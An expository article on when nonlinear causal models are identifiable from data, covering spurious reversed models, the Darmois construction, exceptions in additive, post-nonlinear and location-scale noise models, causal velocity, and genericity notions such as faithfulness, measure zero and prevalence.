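# Independent causal mechanisms and genericity conditions in nonlinear causal identifiability

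## Causal models, identifiability and spurious solutions

Causal discovery is a field of statistics and machine learning that tries to work out from data which variables influence which. Correlations are enough for ordinary prediction, but not for predicting what would happen to one variable if somebody changed another. Experiments answer such questions directly, but they are often expensive or impossible, so researchers look for assumptions under which observational data, or data from a few experiments, determine the causal structure. A result proving that they do is called an identifiability theorem.

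Many identifiability theorems for nonlinear models have exceptions. For most systems that meet the assumptions, only the true causal model fits the data. For a few, a wrong model fits equally well because the parts of the system happen to match one another exactly. Theorists exclude these cases with a further assumption, called a genericity condition. They usually justify it by the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the separate processes in a system do not influence one another and that knowing one gives no information about the others.

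### A model with two variables

Weather stations at high altitude record lower average temperatures than stations near sea level. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use this correlation as their example of a causal relation, since almost everyone would agree that altitude affects temperature and that temperature leaves altitude alone. A structural causal model expresses that view in two assignments:

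A := N_A

T := f(A, N_T)

Here A is altitude, T is temperature, and N_A and N_T are noise variables, which stand for everything else that affects each quantity, such as distance from the coast or prevailing wind. The two noises are statistically independent, which amounts to assuming that no hidden common cause drives both altitude and temperature. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) point out in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and we cannot rearrange the line like an ordinary equation.

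The function f and the distribution of N_T together fix p(t | a), the distribution of temperature at a given altitude. This is the mechanism. The other part of the model is the cause distribution p(a), and the product of the two gives the joint distribution:

p(a, t) = p(a) p(t | a)

Probability theory also permits the opposite factorisation, p(t) p(a | t), and both products reproduce the observations exactly. However, the mechanism p(t | a) summarises the physics of the atmosphere, while no physical process corresponds to p(a | t). The remaining factor, p(a), reflects where people put weather stations.

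Suppose the stations' altitudes A are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 km, and their average temperatures in degrees Celsius follow T := 15 − 6A + N_T, where A is in kilometres and the noise N_T is uniformly distributed between −3 and +3. A station at 1 km then has an average temperature between 6 and 12 degrees.

### Interventions and environments

An intervention replaces one assignment and keeps the rest. A perfect intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a distribution that does not depend on its causes. For example, if a heating system held every station at 15 degrees, the second line of the model would become T := 15 and the altitudes would stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues define a perfect intervention more narrowly, as setting the variable to a constant, whereas the definition here also allows a value drawn at random. An imperfect intervention changes the mechanism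 but may keep the dependence on the causes, as when a warmer climate changes the assignment to T := 17 − 6A + N_T. Altitude has no causes in this model, so any change to its distribution is a perfect intervention.

These calculations assume autonomy, meaning that changing one assignment leaves the others intact. Autonomy can fail when, for example, a medical treatment also changes how patients behave or report their outcomes, so that the equation for the outcome changes along with the treatment (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*).

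Data from the same system before and after an intervention form different environments. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine one dataset of weather stations in Austria and another in Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature given altitude, p(t | a), stays roughly the same because the same physics applies in both. Formally, the Swiss data are then data from the Austrian system after an intervention on altitude.

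### What identifiability means

A causal model is identifiable when the available distributions determine it, up to ambiguities that nobody minds. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, give a formal version, which needs two ingredients. One is a class M of candidate models. The other is an equivalence relation ~ that groups together the models one is content not to tell apart. The class is identifiable up to ~ if, for any two models m and m′ in M,

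m and m′ produce the same distribution ⟹ m ~ m′.

With several environments, the implication applies only if the two models give the same distribution in every environment. The definition concerns whole distributions, so it assumes unlimited data. When identifiability fails, more data of the same kind does not help.

The theorist chooses both ingredients, and these choices limit how informative a theorem can be. Some ambiguities are harmless. For example, measuring the noise N_T in Fahrenheit changes only how the model is written. When the causes themselves are hidden, theorists usually accept not knowing their order or scale. Other ambiguities matter more. For three variables, the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z imply the same conditional independences, so a method that tests only for independence identifies the graph up to a class containing both. That answer is of little use to someone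 who plans to change Z by changing X, which works only in the first chain. With two variables, there are no informative conditional independences, so such a method cannot orient the arrow.

For altitude and temperature, the natural choice is to call two models equivalent if their arrows point the same way. A spurious solution is then a model in M with the arrow reversed that reproduces the distribution exactly.

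### Why one dataset never settles the direction

If M contains every structural causal model with independent noises, with no restriction on the functions, then a spurious solution always exists and can be built with the Darmois construction.

Start from the conditional distribution function F(a | t), the probability that a station with temperature t lies no higher than a. Now feed each station's own altitude and temperature into it and call the result U = F(A | T). Any continuous variable, put through its own distribution function, comes out evenly spread between 0 and 1. So among stations with temperature t, U is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and this holds for every t. The distribution of U therefore does not depend on temperature, which means that U and T are independent. Inverting F recovers the altitude, and the result is a complete causal model in the wrong direction:

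T := N

A := F⁻¹(U | T)

In the invented example, stations averaging 9 degrees are spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 metres, and those averaging 15 degrees between sea level and 500 metres. U is a station's relative position within its band, so a 9-degree station at 750 metres and a 15-degree station at 125 metres both have U = 0.25. The reversed model draws a temperature and a value of U, then places the station that far up the band for that temperature. Its output matches the real data perfectly, but its predictions about interventions are absurd. For example, it predicts that heating every station to 15 degrees would bring them all below 500 metres.

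Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDFM*, restate the result for any joint distribution of two variables. Discrete variables need a different argument because their distribution functions jump, and *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) gives one. The proof splits the table of conditional probabilities into rules that each assign one outcome to every value of the cause, and the noise variable picks the rule. Suppose 80 per cent of cold stations and 30 per cent of warm ones are at high altitude. A noise variable independent of temperature reproduces both figures if it picks "cold stations high, warm ones low" with probability 0.5, "all high" with probability 0.3 and "all low" with probability 0.2.

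The same construction works for any number of variables, taken one at a time. The first component is F(x₁), the second F(x₂ | x₁), the third F(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. Gresele and colleagues use it to show a problem with nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden sources from observed mixtures of them. The construction turns any density into independent, uniformly distributed components, even if the true sources were not independent, and a different order of the variables generally gives different components. Finding independent components is therefore not evidence of having found the sources. Gresele and colleagues describe a second family of counterexamples, which starts from a correct solution, converts each source to a standard normal distribution, rotates the sources jointly, and converts them back. Rotation does not change the joint normal distribution,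 so the result has the same distribution as the true sources but mixes them.

### Universal and exceptional ambiguity

We can call an ambiguity universal if spurious solutions exist for every distribution in the class, as in the Darmois construction, and exceptional if they exist only for special distributions. The two kinds need different remedies, and much of the argument over genericity conditions depends on distinguishing them.

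Assuming that a system is typical does not resolve a universal ambiguity, because typical systems have spurious solutions too. Only a narrower class of models or further data can help. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) explains that methods for the two-variable case usually assume some property that holds in the true causal direction and fails in the reverse one. Success on standard benchmarks is weaker evidence for these properties than it may look, because the makers of most of the common benchmark datasets built in assumptions such as additive noise. Training on very large datasets does not avoid the problem either. Qiao and colleagues train a general-purpose model on synthetic causal systems, but their guarantee that it finds the true graph requires that no wrong graph in the whole space of mechanisms can mimic the right one. Their method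 therefore still depends on an assumption, which now concerns the range of systems behind the training data instead of the choice of algorithm.

Restricting the model class can reduce an ambiguity that affects every distribution to one that affects only exceptional ones. In additive noise models, for example, the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. The true model in the example belongs to this class, but the reversed model does not, because altitudes span 1,000 metres at 9 degrees and only 500 metres at 15, whereas additive noise would have the same spread at every temperature. The restriction rules out the reversed model in this way for most distributions. The best known of the few exceptions is a linear relation with normally distributed altitude and noise, where the spread of altitudes is the same at every temperature.

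*Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) measures how rare such cases are in a wider family. The quantile partial effect is the rate at which a given quantile of the effect changes with the cause, and the paper assumes it is a weighted sum of k functions. For a given mechanism, the cause distributions that permit a reversed fit lie in a set of at most k + 2 dimensions within an infinite-dimensional space of distributions. Additive noise is the case k = 1, where the bound is three.

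Data from a second country can also rule out a reversed model, but only with a further assumption. Suppose the Swiss stations lie evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 metres. The mechanism p(t | a) is unchanged, but 9-degree stations now lie between 1,000 and 1,500 metres, so p(a | t) has changed, and so has p(t). A reversed model can still fit both countries if both of its parts may change at once, because the Darmois construction applies to each dataset separately. It generally fails if we assume that only one mechanism differs between the environments. Even then, if imperfect interventions are allowed, two different distributions of altitude might produce exactly the same distribution of temperature, and a reversed model could then treat the difference between the countries as a change in its altitude mechanism alone.

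That last case is fine-tuned, because it needs a coincidence between the mechanism and the two altitude distributions. A property is fine-tuned if it holds only because separate parts of a model stand in an exact relation that a small change to one of them would break. The Beuchet chair, a well-known optical illusion, is an example. Its disconnected pieces stand at different distances and line up to look like an ordinary chair from one particular spot, but a viewer who steps to the side sees separate pieces. Schölkopf and colleagues note that vision normally relies on the object being independent of the viewer's position, which vision researchers call the generic viewpoint assumption.

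The illusion also shows the difference between the two ambiguities. Any view through one motionless eye fits both the scene itself and a scene twice as large and twice as far away. This is true from every spot in the room, so assuming a generic viewpoint does not resolve the ambiguity, and the viewer has to move or already know how big chairs are. The scattered pieces look like a chair only from a special spot, which the generic viewpoint assumption excludes.

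A genericity condition in causal inference likewise excludes exceptional cases. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) imposes one on hidden causal variables, and argues that it should hold for randomly chosen mechanisms and "can only be violated if they are fine-tuned to each other". The paper compares the cases the condition excludes with the exceptions in two-variable models.

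The term "non-generic" can describe either the true system or a wrong model. In an exceptional ambiguity, the parts of the true system happen to match so well that a wrong model becomes possible. In the Darmois construction, the true system can be ordinary and only the wrong model is contrived: F⁻¹(U | T) depends on the altitude distribution as well as on the physics, so moving the stations would change it. Gresele and colleagues therefore call such solutions "non-generic", even though they exist for every density. A condition on the true mechanisms cannot exclude them. Excluding them requires a criterion that detects contrivance in the candidate model, which demands considerably more of the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

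## When a reversed two-variable model can fit

If altitude and noise are both normally distributed and the relation is linear, a reversed additive noise model fits as well as the true one. To find out whether other exceptions exist, theorists write the logarithm of the joint density once for the true model and once for a hypothetical reversed model. They then differentiate to eliminate the unknown parts of the reversed model. This leaves a differential equation that links the cause distribution to the mechanism, and every exception must satisfy it.

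### The differential equation for additive noise

Patrik Hoyer, Dominik Janzing and colleagues worked this out in 2008, in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery with Additive Noise Models*. Xi, Dance and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models*, reach the same equation by a different route. Suppose that X causes Y and that

Y = f(X) + N,

with N independent of X. Let π(x, y) be the logarithm of the joint density, ξ(x) the logarithm of the cause density p(x), and ν the logarithm of the noise density. The noise behind an observation (x, y) is y − f(x), so

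π(x, y) = ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)).

Now suppose that a reversed additive model X = g(Y) + M also fits, with M independent of Y. If μ is the log density of M, then

π(x, y) = log p(y) + μ(x − g(y)).

Subscripts on π stand for partial derivatives, so that π_xy is the derivative taken once in x and once in y. The term log p(y) disappears on differentiating in x, which leaves π_xx = μ″(x − g(y)) and π_xy = −g′(y) μ″(x − g(y)). Dividing one by the other gives

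π_xx / π_xy = −1 / g′(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so we can look for a reversed model without guessing g or the distribution of M. We compute the ratio from the forward model and check whether it changes with x.

The forward model gives π_xx = ξ″ + ν″f′² − ν′f″ and π_xy = −ν″f′, where f and ξ are functions of x, and ν and its derivatives take the value at y − f(x). Setting the x-derivative of the ratio to zero and collecting terms yields

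ξ‴ = ξ″ (f″/f′ − f′ν‴/ν″) + f′f″ (ν′ν‴/ν″ − 2ν″) + ν′ (f‴ − f″²/f′)

wherever ν″f′ is not zero.

Once the function f, the distribution of N and one value of y are fixed, everything in the equation except ξ is a known function of x, and the equation is a third-order linear ordinary differential equation. If ν″f′ does not vanish on the interval considered, the values of ξ, ξ′ and ξ″ at a single point determine the whole solution. So the cause distributions that permit a reversed fit lie in a three-dimensional affine space, meaning one particular solution plus any linear combination of three fixed functions. The space of all cause distributions is infinite-dimensional.

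In this count, the mechanism, including the noise distribution, is fixed and only the cause distribution varies. Three is an upper limit because the density must integrate to one, which removes one dimension, and because the same ξ must satisfy a further equation for every other value of y. For many mechanisms, no cause distribution satisfies all of these equations.

A linear f with normal noise reaches the limit. Then f″ and ν‴ are zero and the equation reduces to ξ‴ = 0, whose solutions are the parabolas ξ = a + bx + cx². A parabola that opens downwards is the log density of a normal distribution, so a normal cause distribution with any mean and variance permits a reversed fit.

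### Normal noise

If the noise is normal with variance σ², the equation can be solved completely. Here ν″ = −1/σ² and ν‴ = 0, which leaves

ξ‴ = ξ″ f″/f′ + 2f′f″/σ² + ν′ (f‴ − f″²/f′).

The value of y now enters only through ν′, which equals −(y − f(x))/σ². Since ξ does not depend on y, the bracket after ν′ must be zero. That is the same as requiring that f″/f′ be constant. Call the constant k. Then f′ = A·exp(kx) for some nonzero A, and the remaining equation is

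ξ‴ = kξ″ + (2kA²/σ²) exp(2kx).

If k is not zero, its solutions are

ξ″ = (2A²/σ²) exp(2kx) + C·exp(kx),

with C a free constant. Moving in the direction in which kx increases, the first term eventually dominates whatever C is. The second derivative of the log density then grows without limit, the log density itself goes to infinity, and no probability density can do that. Hence k = 0, the function f is a straight line, and the cause is normal.

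The derivation divided by f′, so it does not directly cover a function with a flat point, such as x³. For a reversed model to fit, the slope of such a function would have to be an exponential on each side of the flat point. An exponential does not approach zero at any finite x, so the slope could not be zero at the flat point. With normal noise, then, a reversed model can fit only if f is linear and the cause is normal, or if f is constant, in which case X has no effect on Y.

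Numbers make the exception concrete. Keep the rule T := 15 − 6A + N_T, but let altitudes be normal with mean 1 km and standard deviation 0.5 km, and let the noise be normal with standard deviation 4 degrees. (A few of these stations lie below sea level, which does the arithmetic no harm.) Temperatures then have mean 9 and standard deviation 5, and the model

A := 1.54 − 0.06T + M,

with M normal, independent of T and with a standard deviation of 0.4 km, reproduces the joint distribution exactly. According to this model, heating a station by 10 degrees would lower it by 600 metres. If the true relation between altitude and temperature bends at all, and the noise stays normal, no distribution of altitudes makes a reversed additive model fit. With a slight bend and a modest sample, of course, nobody could tell the difference.

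### A linear relation with a curved reverse

If both models must be linear, the reversed model can fit only when the variables are normally distributed. The LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic models) family of methods relies on this. If the reversed function may be curved, the reversed model can also fit in other cases.

Take two independent waiting times V and W, both exponentially distributed with mean 1. Set X = log V and N = log W, and let Y = −X + N. This is a linear additive noise model, and Y is the logarithm of the ratio W/V. For exponential waiting times the total V + W is independent of the ratio W/V: knowing how long both waits took together gives no information about how the time was divided. Since V + W = V(1 + W/V), taking logarithms gives

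X = −log(1 + exp(Y)) + M, with M = log(V + W),

and M is independent of Y. The reversed model is additive too, though its function is a curve.

The general equation determines which cause distributions allow this. For a slope of −1 and this noise, it reduces to ξ‴ = ξ″, and the solutions that are log densities have the form ξ = a + bx − C·exp(x) with b and C positive. These are the log densities of logarithms of gamma-distributed variables, and the gamma family includes the exponential. With a slope of −1.1, the equation becomes ξ‴ = 1.1ξ″. The log density of the logarithm of an exponential waiting time does not solve this equation, so the reversed model fails because the slope, noise distribution and cause distribution have to match exactly.

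### The five exceptions of the post-nonlinear model

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2009), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, found exceptions of this kind while studying a larger class. Their model is

Y = f₂(f₁(X) + N),

in which f₁ is the effect of the cause and f₂ is an invertible distortion, such as a sensor whose reading is not proportional to the quantity it measures. The additive noise model is the special case without distortion. A reversed model has the form X = g₂(g₁(Y) + M), with an invertible distortion g₂ of its own.

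To undo both distortions, let Z = f₂⁻¹(Y) and S = g₂⁻¹(X), and let h = f₁ ∘ g₂, so that h(S) = f₁(X). Then Z = h(S) + N, and S is a function of Z plus M. An additive noise model therefore holds between S and Z in both directions, so the equation derived above holds with S in place of X and h in place of f. However, the reversed model's distortion g₂ can be chosen freely, which produces exceptions that the additive class does not have.

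For example, let Y = X + X³ + N with normal noise N. No additive noise model fits in the reverse direction, whatever the distribution of X, because the function is not linear. A post-nonlinear model does fit in reverse if X + X³ is normal. In that case X + X³ and Y are jointly normal, so X + X³ is a linear function of Y plus independent noise, and inverting the cubic gives X. Whether this system is identifiable therefore depends on which class of reverse models we consider.

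To find all the exceptions, Zhang and Hyvärinen rewrite the equation as a sum of four products that must equal zero everywhere. Each product is a function of S times a function of N. Equations of this form have a short, known list of solution types. Checking each type leaves five cases, stated here for densities that are positive on the whole line and three times differentiable.

| Case | Noise N | Cause S, with the reversed model's distortion undone | Function h |
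|---|---|---|---|
| I | normal | normal | linear, and the reverse function is linear too |
| II | log-gamma | log-gamma | linear; the reverse function is strictly monotonic, and its slope tends to zero at one end |
| III | log-gamma | exponential tail on at least one side, but not log-gamma | strictly monotonic, with a slope that tends to zero at one end |
| IV | log-gamma | generalised mixture of two exponentials | as in case III |
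| V | generalised mixture of two exponentials | exponential tails on both sides | as in case III |

"Log-gamma" here means a constant multiple of the logarithm of a gamma variable. Its log density is c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄, and Zhang and Hyvärinen call this form log-mixed-linear-and-exponential. A generalised mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to (c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃exp(c₄v)) raised to some power, as the logistic distribution does. A density has an exponential tail if the slope of its logarithm approaches a nonzero constant.

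The cases in the table overlap. The waiting-time example is case II if X is the cause. If we take Y as the cause instead, the noise M is log-gamma, Y has a logistic distribution, and the slope of −log(1 + exp(y)) tends to zero as y goes to minus infinity, so the same joint distribution also falls under case IV. Each case gives only necessary conditions. A model with the right kinds of distribution still needs matching constants, as we saw with the slope of −1.1.

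Two corollaries are easier to use than the table. The direction is identifiable if the noise is not normal, log-gamma, or a generalised mixture of two exponentials. It is also identifiable if f₁ is not invertible, for instance if a crop's yield first rises and then falls with temperature, because h is invertible in all five cases. Both corollaries require the second derivative of the noise's log density to be zero at isolated points at most.

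The paper only outlines the proof of the full list, and for some solutions the argument relies on a qualitative study of differential equations instead of a formula. Simulations support two of the cases. For case II, Zhang and Hyvärinen drew 2,000 pairs with slope −1, applied a distortion to each variable, and fitted post-nonlinear models in both directions with neural networks. They then tested whether the estimated noise was independent of the assumed cause. The test statistic was 0.14 against a rejection threshold of 0.43 in the true direction, and 0.18 against 0.58 in the reversed one, so the test rejected neither model. Case V has no solution in elementary functions, so they constructed an instance numerically. The test again rejected neither direction, with 0.30 against 0.51 and 0.41 against 0.69. Failing to detect dependence is weak evidence of independence. The algebra provides stronger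 support for case II, but case V depends largely on the numerical solution.

A 2005 theorem by Achard and Jutten on separating mixed signals implied that, for invertible f₁, normality was the only exception to identifiability. Cases II to V are counterexamples.

Later work usually assumes that none of the five cases holds. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026) do so explicitly in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, but their method allows for the assumption to fail. It tests the two directions separately and favours one only if it rejects the other. If it rejects neither, the result is inconclusive, which they interpret as a sign of possible non-identifiability or too small a sample. The test cannot distinguish between the two. If it rejects both directions, the model class is probably wrong.

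### Noise whose spread depends on the cause

Additive noise has the same spread at every value of the cause, which is often unrealistic. A location-scale noise model relaxes this:

Y = f(X) + g(X)·N,

where g is positive and N is independent of X. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, illustrate the need for it with a synthetic dataset whose noise really does vary in scale. An additive model picked the wrong direction there, by a margin in log-likelihood of about 0.001, which is close to a coin toss. The location-scale model picked the right one by about 0.155.

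The wider class has a price, which the original station example happens to show. There, the stations at any given temperature are spread evenly over a band of altitudes, and a reversed additive model fails because the width of the band changes with temperature. But if l(t) is the bottom of the band and w(t) its width, then

A = l(T) + w(T)·U,

with U uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of T. This is a location-scale model in the wrong direction, and it fits perfectly. It depends on the exact evenness of the altitudes. If stations became steadily more common with altitude, the distribution within each band would be lopsided by an amount that differed from band to band, and a single noise variable could not produce them all.

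Immer and colleagues study smooth densities on the whole line, so uniform distributions fall outside their theorem. If a location-scale model fits in both directions, the joint density must satisfy

π_yy + (g/G) π_xy + (g′/G) π_y = 0, with G = g f′ + g′ (y − f),

at every point where G is not zero. In this partial differential equation, π is the sum of log p(y) and log p(x | y), and the reversed model restricts p(x | y) to the location-scale form. For constant g the last term drops out and the equation becomes a ratio condition like the one for additive noise.

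Eric Strobl and Thomas Lasko independently derived the same equation, apart from a sign error that Immer and colleagues correct. At a fixed value x₀ of X, it is a second-order ordinary differential equation for log p(y), so the possible solutions form a two-dimensional affine space. This count fixes the reversed conditional distribution p(x | y) near x₀, along with the values of g, g′ and G there, and lets the distribution of the effect vary. Hoyer and colleagues' count of three for additive noise instead fixes the true mechanism and varies the cause distribution, so the two counts are not comparable.

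Each further value of X gives another equation in y, and a reversed model requires one density p(y) that solves them all. Immer and colleagues conclude that this happens only for very special combinations. Special combinations do exist for smooth densities, however. Let the joint density be proportional to

exp(−(x² + y² + x²y²)/2).

Suppose the cause X has density proportional to exp(−x²/2)/√(1 + x²) and Y = N/√(1 + X²), where N is standard normal noise. Given X = x, Y is then normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + x²). The joint density is symmetric in x and y because the cause density contains the same square root as the mechanism, so X = M/√(1 + Y²) also holds, where M is standard normal noise. If X were normal and the mechanism stayed the same, the distribution of X given Y = y would change shape with y, and the reversed model would fail.

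In 2023 Immer and colleagues knew of no complete list of exceptions comparable to the five cases. Klippert and Marx (2026) report in *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* that an exhaustive list still does not exist. They cite characterisations for normal noise (2021), uniform and continuous Bernoulli noise (2023), and exponential family models (2025). In their experiments, methods that assume symmetric noise perform worse when the true noise is skewed, because a misfitted spread leaves a dependence between the estimated noise and the cause. An estimator that assumes the wrong noise can therefore infer the wrong direction even when the model is identifiable.

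### Causal velocity

Xi and colleagues treat additive, post-nonlinear and location-scale models together by describing the mechanism without referring to the noise distribution. If a station at 1 km with an average temperature of 9 degrees were moved to 1.1 km, with every other influence unchanged, its temperature would be 8.4 degrees. Repeating this for every altitude traces a curve through the starting point. The slope of that curve is the causal velocity v(y, x), which here is −6 degrees per kilometre everywhere.

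Familiar model classes correspond to simple restrictions on the velocity v. In an additive noise model, v is f′(x), which does not depend on y, so all the curves are parallel. In a location-scale model, v is a linear function of y, with coefficients that may vary with x. In a post-nonlinear model, v is a product of a function of x and a function of y. Choosing v directly, for example as a quadratic function, can give models outside all these classes.

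As x increases, the conditional density p(y | x) moves along the curves much as a dye moves with a current. The equation that expresses conservation of the dye becomes

∂_x log p(y | x) = −∂_y v − v·∂_y log p(y | x).

Xi and colleagues prove that, for smooth densities with full support, a structural causal model with velocity v can produce the data if and only if this equation holds. The equation does not include the noise distribution, and all its terms other than v can be estimated from observations.

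Differentiating in y gives an expression for π_xy, and the reversed model, with velocity w(x, y), gives a second expression for the same quantity. Both directions fit exactly when the two agree:

∂_y(∂_y v + v·π_y) = ∂_x(∂_x w + w·π_x).

For additive noise, v = f′(x) and w = g′(y), so the condition becomes f′(x)·π_yy = g′(y)·π_xx. Requiring g′ to depend on y alone then gives Hoyer and colleagues' equation. But if v and w are unrestricted, the condition rules out no smooth joint density, because every such density has a velocity in each direction. This is the Darmois construction in another form.

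For location-scale models Xi and colleagues manage to eliminate the unknown functions of the reversed model altogether. A reversed fit requires that the quotient of

∂_x(π_xy/π_xx) and 1 + ∂_x(π_x/π_xx)

be independent of x. Unlike the equation of Immer and colleagues, this criterion contains no parameters of the reversed model, so in principle we could insert a true mechanism and solve for the cause distributions that violate identifiability. Written out, it involves fourth derivatives of the log density, and Xi and colleagues could not give its solutions a simple interpretation. They expect that a general analysis, if one is possible, will need new techniques.

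They also tested whether the greater flexibility helps on three kinds of synthetic data that existing classes do not describe, using 100 datasets of 2,000 points for each kind. Velocity models with a few parameters found the right direction in up to 100, 79 and 95 per cent of datasets, compared with 86, 50 and 61 per cent for the location-scale method of Immer and colleagues. These are the best results over several ways of estimating the density's derivatives, so a user who had to choose one in advance would do less well. In a test case, the method recovered the velocity almost perfectly with the exact derivatives but made errors in the tails with estimated ones.

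### Counting exceptions with quantile slopes

*Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* turns the velocity into a count of exceptions. The quantile partial effect equals the causal velocity for mechanisms that increase or decrease strictly with the noise, but its definition needs only the conditional distribution function F(y | x):

ψ(y, x) = −∂_x F / ∂_y F.

The paper assumes that ψ is a weighted sum of k functions, φ₁(y) to φ_k(y). These functions depend only on the effect and must be known in advance, while the weights may be any functions of x. Additive noise uses the single function 1, and location-scale noise uses 1 and y. The assumption does not cover the post-nonlinear model, because that model's function of y comes from an unknown distortion.

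If the assumption also holds in the reversed direction, the conservation equation gives

π_xy + c₁(y)·E₁ + … + c_k(y)·E_k = 0, with E_j = ∂_x(φ_j(x)·π_x + φ_j′(x)).

For a fixed y, this makes k + 1 functions of x linearly dependent, so their Wronskian must vanish. The Wronskian is the determinant whose rows contain the functions and their derivatives up to the k-th. Each E_j contains ξ″, so these derivatives raise the order to k + 2. For a given mechanism and noise distribution, the condition is therefore a differential equation of order k + 2 for the log density of the cause, and k + 2 starting values fix a solution. For k = 1, the condition is π_xy·π_xxx = π_xx·π_xxy, the same ratio condition as for additive noise, and three starting values fix a solution.

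As in Hoyer and colleagues' count, the mechanism and the noise distribution stay fixed while the cause distribution varies. The forward assumption does not restrict p(x), so the set of systems under study remains infinite-dimensional. The exceptions form a set of small dimension, but this does not by itself show that real systems avoid them. For k above 1 the equation is nonlinear and may have no solution or more than one. The proof therefore assumes regularity conditions, such as global Lipschitz continuity (a limit on how fast the equation's right-hand side can change), and does not derive them from the model.

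For location-scale noise the bound is four, which is consistent with Strobl and Lasko's bound of two because they treat more quantities as known. Let Y be the true cause in their equation, so that p(x | y) is the true mechanism and the model from X to Y is the spurious one. The coefficients at x₀ are then g/G = 1/(b + ay) and g′/G = a/(b + ay), where a = g′(x₀)/g(x₀) and b = f′(x₀) − a·f(x₀). Strobl and Lasko treat a and b, which are features of the spurious model, as known. If we know only the true mechanism, we must allow for any a and b, which adds two dimensions to their two. With additive noise, a is zero and only b is unknown, so the total is three.

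Because ψ depends only on the observed distribution, the assumption can hold for systems that are not simple cause-and-effect pairs. One of the paper's examples has a hidden common cause Z:

X = Z + W, Y = exp(X² + Z + U),

with Z, W and U independent and standard normal. The slope of the quantile curves is (2x + 0.5)·y. The part 2xy is the effect of X, and 0.5y comes from Z. Since the slope is a multiple of y, the assumption holds with the functions 1 and y, and a location-scale model without any hidden cause produces the same data. The paper counts this as an advantage, because the method does not need to assume that hidden common causes are absent. The method would still favour the correct arrow here if the reversed assumption fails, but anyone who took the fitted slope as the effect of an intervention on X would be wrong by 0.5y.

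## What generic means

Theorists call a system generic if it lies outside a negligible set of exceptions, such as the set of at most three dimensions found for additive noise models. "Generic" has several technical meanings, and a set can be negligible under one of them and large under another. Faithfulness, the assumption that a distribution has only the conditional independences that the causal graph implies, is the classical case for comparing these meanings. Writers on newer genericity conditions often cite it as the precedent.

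### Cancelling paths

Suppose that exercise X lowers a person's weight Z directly but also raises appetite Y, which raises weight:

X := N_X

Y := aX + N_Y

Z := cX + bY + N_Z

The noises are independent and standard normal. Substituting the second line into the third gives Z = (c + ab)X + bN_Y + N_Z, so the covariance of exercise and weight is c + ab. The graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence. But if c = −ab, for example with a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = −0.3, the direct path cancels the indirect one and exercise is independent of weight.

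A wrong model then fits. Draw X as before, draw Z independently with variance 1.36, and set

Y := 0.5X + 0.44Z + M,

where M is independent normal noise with variance 0.74. Up to rounding, this reproduces the joint distribution exactly. In this model appetite has no effect on weight, so a drug that lowered appetite by one unit would leave weight unchanged. In the true model it would lower weight by 0.6. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness chooses the wrong model, because the graph X → Y ← Z implies the one independence in the data and the true graph does not.

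### Zero volume

The cancellation is fine-tuned, since for given a and b only one value of c produces it. In the three-dimensional space of path strengths, the equation c = −ab describes a surface, which has zero volume. Lebesgue measure extends volume to any finite number of dimensions, and "generic" most often means "outside a set of Lebesgue measure zero".

The roots of any polynomial that is not zero everywhere form a set of zero volume. With one variable, there are finitely many roots. With several, fixing all but the last leaves a polynomial in one variable, which has finitely many roots unless all its coefficients are zero. Those coefficients are polynomials in the fixed variables, and by the same argument with one variable fewer, they are all zero only on a set of zero volume. So there are finitely many roots for almost every choice of the fixed variables, and integrating over those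 choices gives a total volume of zero.

In linear models with normal noise, every conditional independence is a polynomial equation in the path strengths. If the graph does not imply the independence, some choice of strengths violates it, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere and its zeros have measure zero. Finitely many variables have only finitely many independences, so the unfaithful strengths also have measure zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this in 1993. Meek's *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995) gave the counterpart for discrete variables, whose parameters are conditional probabilities. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) note in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* that Meek's proof relied on a property that binary distributions do not always have, and that Meek published a correct proof in 1998.

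A polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, and the same holds for real-analytic functions (those that equal a power series around each point) on a connected domain. To prove that such a function is nonzero for almost all parameter values, it is therefore enough to find one value where it is nonzero. This does not hold for all smooth functions. For example, the function that equals exp(−1/x) for positive x and zero elsewhere has derivatives of every order, yet it is zero on half the line. A single example is therefore not enough to prove genericity in theorems that assume only that nonlinear mechanisms have a few derivatives.

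### Spaces without a volume

If the mechanism can be any function, or the cause can have any distribution, the space of possibilities is infinite-dimensional and has no Lebesgue measure. Moving a set should not change its volume. But in an infinite-dimensional space, a ball contains infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal size, which would all have the same volume. If that volume were positive, the large ball would have infinite volume.

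The simplest way to show that exceptions to identifiability are rare is to count dimensions. For a linear mechanism with normal noise, the exceptions are normally distributed causes, whose log density is a parabola. If we multiply any cause density by exp(t·sin x) and rescale it, we add t·sin x and a constant to the log density, and at most one value of t can make the result a parabola. Drawing t at random from a continuous distribution therefore avoids the exceptions with probability one, whichever density we start from. Prevalence generalises this idea. A set is "shy" if we can fix one distribution of random perturbations that moves every starting point outside the set with probability one. The complement of a shy set is prevalent. In finitely many dimensions, the shy sets are those with zero volume.

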